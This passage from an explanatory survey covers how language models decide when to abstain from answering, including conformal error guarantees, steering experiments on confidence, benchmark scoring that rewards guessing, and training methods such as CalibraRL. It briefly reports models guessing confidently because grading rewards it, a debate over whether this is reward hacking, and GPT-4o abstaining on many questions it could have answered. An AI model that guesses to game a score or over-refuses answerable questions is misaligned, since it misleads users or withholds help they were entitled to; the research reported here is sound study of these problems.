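The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. With 999 graded answers and a limit of 5%, the system can release at most 49 that are wrong. The detector in the earlier example releases 60 wrong answers per 1,000, so it would need a stricter threshold.

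The guarantee is that the chance of giving a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over the random draw of questions. As Terven and colleagues point out, this differs from selective risk, which is the error rate among answered questions only. The guarantee counts abstentions as questions without an error, so with α set to 5%, a system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 49 wrong meets the limit, although 8.2% of its answers are wrong. The limit is also an average over subjects, so the system may do much worse on some of them.

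The method works even when the score is poorly calibrated or uninformative. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and its score is no better than chance, it can meet the limit by answering about a quarter of the questions, and a better score lets it answer more.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the graded questions and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. This holds if all of them are drawn at random from the same stream of user questions. The guarantee no longer holds if the graded answers come from TriviaQA and the system is then deployed on NQ-Open, because the new questions are not exchangeable with the graded ones.

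### How models act on their own confidence

A model can also decide for itself when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether these decisions depend on the model's confidence. The researchers turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and had each model answer all of them to measure its confidence in each answer. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

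GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could choose a fifth option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when this confidence was about 77%.

But GPT-4o chose poorly which questions to skip. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only 5.4 points higher than when it answered everything. Comparing the two rounds suggests it would have got roughly 60% of the skipped questions right. The prompt may have made it too cautious by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all did.

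To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest towards high. This shows that a change inside the model can control abstention, but some of the effect was built in because the steering direction was partly based on how much probability the model gave to the abstention option. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, even though the model answered nearly three times as many.

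Confidence stated in words also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at predicting which answers were right.

If models act on confidence, a developer might hope to set the threshold in the prompt. The researchers told models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and otherwise to ask for advice from a model that knows every answer. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, but it did not follow the number closely. The value of T at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

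T = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

At a confidence of 80%, this gives about 46%, so GPT-4o abstained on many questions that the instruction told it to answer. Gemma abstained too rarely with the same prompt, on less than 5% of questions until T reached 80%. Its abstention rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and at T = 100% it exceeded 80% with 13 of 20 paraphrases. The researchers used the paraphrase that produced the most abstentions at that setting.

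Terven and colleagues also stated the threshold in the prompt, and Qwen3-14B still answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. Reinforcement learning with rewards based on the threshold made the model abstain much more, but none of the changes they compared improved results consistently across three training runs. For now, applying a threshold to a score outside the model seems more dependable than asking the model to apply one.

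### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests give abstentions no credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". They examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that reduces hallucinations can appear to make a model worse.

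Kalai and colleagues demonstrated this on SimpleQA with four commercial models, using a sample-agreement detector with just two samples. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the percentage of all questions that each model got right and wrong. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

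| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so it would lower their scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy. If each wrong answer were penalized by about half a point or more, the check would raise every model's score.

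They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Kalai and colleagues had proposed in 2025 that mainstream benchmarks should tell models the confidence threshold. In the 2026 study, when the question stated a rule equivalent to losing 1 point per error, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check, and to 0.30 with it. When the stated rules were equivalent to losing 3 and 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

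The study reports that its method improved scores under every open rubric, including the one with no penalty. Under that rubric, though, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that accuracy scores would reward the same check once the rule is stated. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows stated rules well might still guess in everyday use.

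A language model can decline to answer by generating "I don't know", and training can make that reply more or less probable. The abstention experiments also show that models give such replies more often when their confidence is low. Both points count against *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which rejects the idea that incentives cause hallucination. It argues that a model has to produce a next token and has no mechanism for withholding an answer, so it can't be choosing to guess.

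*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower objection that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of wrong answers without separating them in an experiment. A model may answer wrongly because it can't retrieve the fact or because training rewarded it for not abstaining. The objection seems fair, since Kalai and colleagues' results show that accuracy scores penalise a useful check, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from such scores.

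*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees with the argument about benchmarks but adds that people who rate responses often prefer confident ones to hedged ones. Models trained on those ratings learn to favor confident responses too, so changing the benchmarks alone might not be enough to discourage guessing.

### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partly right answer earns 0. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. The original set, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without search and are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

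If a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining scores zero, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with an accuracy of 36%.

Scores have risen greatly since then. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led in December 2026 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Version 1.1 also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

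The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The lowest rates were 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4. The third lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, which, judging by its name, has only 1.7 billion parameters. A low rate therefore doesn't require much knowledge. A model that answered 10% of the questions correctly, got 4% wrong and abstained on the rest would have a rate of 4.4%, but a net score of only 6.

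The rate for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, can be estimated from its other scores. Its net score is 12 points below its accuracy, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to get 21% right, so it gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on about 57% (12/21) of those. Rounding in the published scores could put the true figure anywhere between about 51% and 63%, which is over half across the whole range.

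This may be a sensible policy under the benchmark's rules. Leaving aside partly right answers, the model attempted about 91% of the questions and got 87% of those right. If each answer had an 87% chance of being right, attempting all of them would have been the correct decision, and the hallucination rate would still have been 57%, because it covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly.

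AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered and whether it was right, but doesn't collect confidence scores, so each model has a single point on a risk–coverage plot. Claude Fable 5.2 has a coverage of about 91% and a risk of about 13%. The benchmark can't show how far a detector could reduce that risk by withholding more of the answers.

### Searching or asking a stronger model

Instead of abstaining, a system can look up the answer or pass the question to a stronger model. Suppose this gives a right answer with probability s and costs c points in time and money. Answering from memory is better when

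p > s − c / (1 + L)

If a search succeeds 90% of the time and loses 0.2 points, and an error loses 3 points, the confidence threshold for answering from memory is 0.9 − 0.2/4 = 0.85. This is higher than the 0.75 threshold when the only alternative is abstaining, because searching has a higher expected score than abstaining. The system should therefore look up questions with confidence between 0.75 and 0.85 that it would otherwise answer from memory.

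In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the system could search for the 300 flagged questions. If 90% of these searches gave a right answer, the system would have 640 + 270 = 910 right answers and 90 wrong ones. Searching for every question with the same success rate would give only 900 right answers and take more than three times as many searches. But flagged questions are likely to be harder to look up. If searches succeeded on only 80% of them, the system would get 880 right.

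The 2022 study that introduced PopQA tested a simple version of this idea, using the popularity of a question's subject instead of a confidence score. Its system searched only when the subject was less popular, which was cheaper and more accurate than always searching. Retrieved passages can mislead a model about facts it already knows, so skipping some searches can prevent errors.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate could suit systems that search, because it would recognise when to use a tool. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, but they did not test it with search.

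A model still has to decide whether to abstain after searching, because the passages may not contain the answer or the model may misread them. *CalibraRL* trains models to make this decision. Every question comes with five passages from Wikipedia, so the study doesn't test when to search.

The method uses reinforcement learning, with a base reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It then subtracts half the squared difference between the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the answer's mean token probability. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 therefore gets −1.4, and one with 0.3 gets about −1.05. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. With seven other attempts, it is about 0.5 if all are wrong and about −0.5 if all are right.

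The table compares this with two alternatives for Llama-3-8B, as percentages of all questions. In the first row, the model was only told to abstain when unsure. TruthRL is an earlier training method with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | NQ right | NQ wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27.5 | 36.6 | 51.1 | 23.8 |
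| TruthRL | 33.7 | 19.4 | 68.3 | 18.9 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 60.9 | 15.0 |

On Natural Questions (NQ), CalibraRL gave two thirds fewer wrong answers than the prompted model, while its share of right answers hardly changed. It gave fewer wrong answers than TruthRL, but also fewer right ones. It scores higher than TruthRL on NQ if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1 point, and on TriviaQA only if the penalty is more than about 1.9 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.65.

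As with recalibration, the training carried over only partly to other questions. After training on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B gave more right answers than wrong ones on NQ, but slightly more wrong than right on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, even when given the passages.
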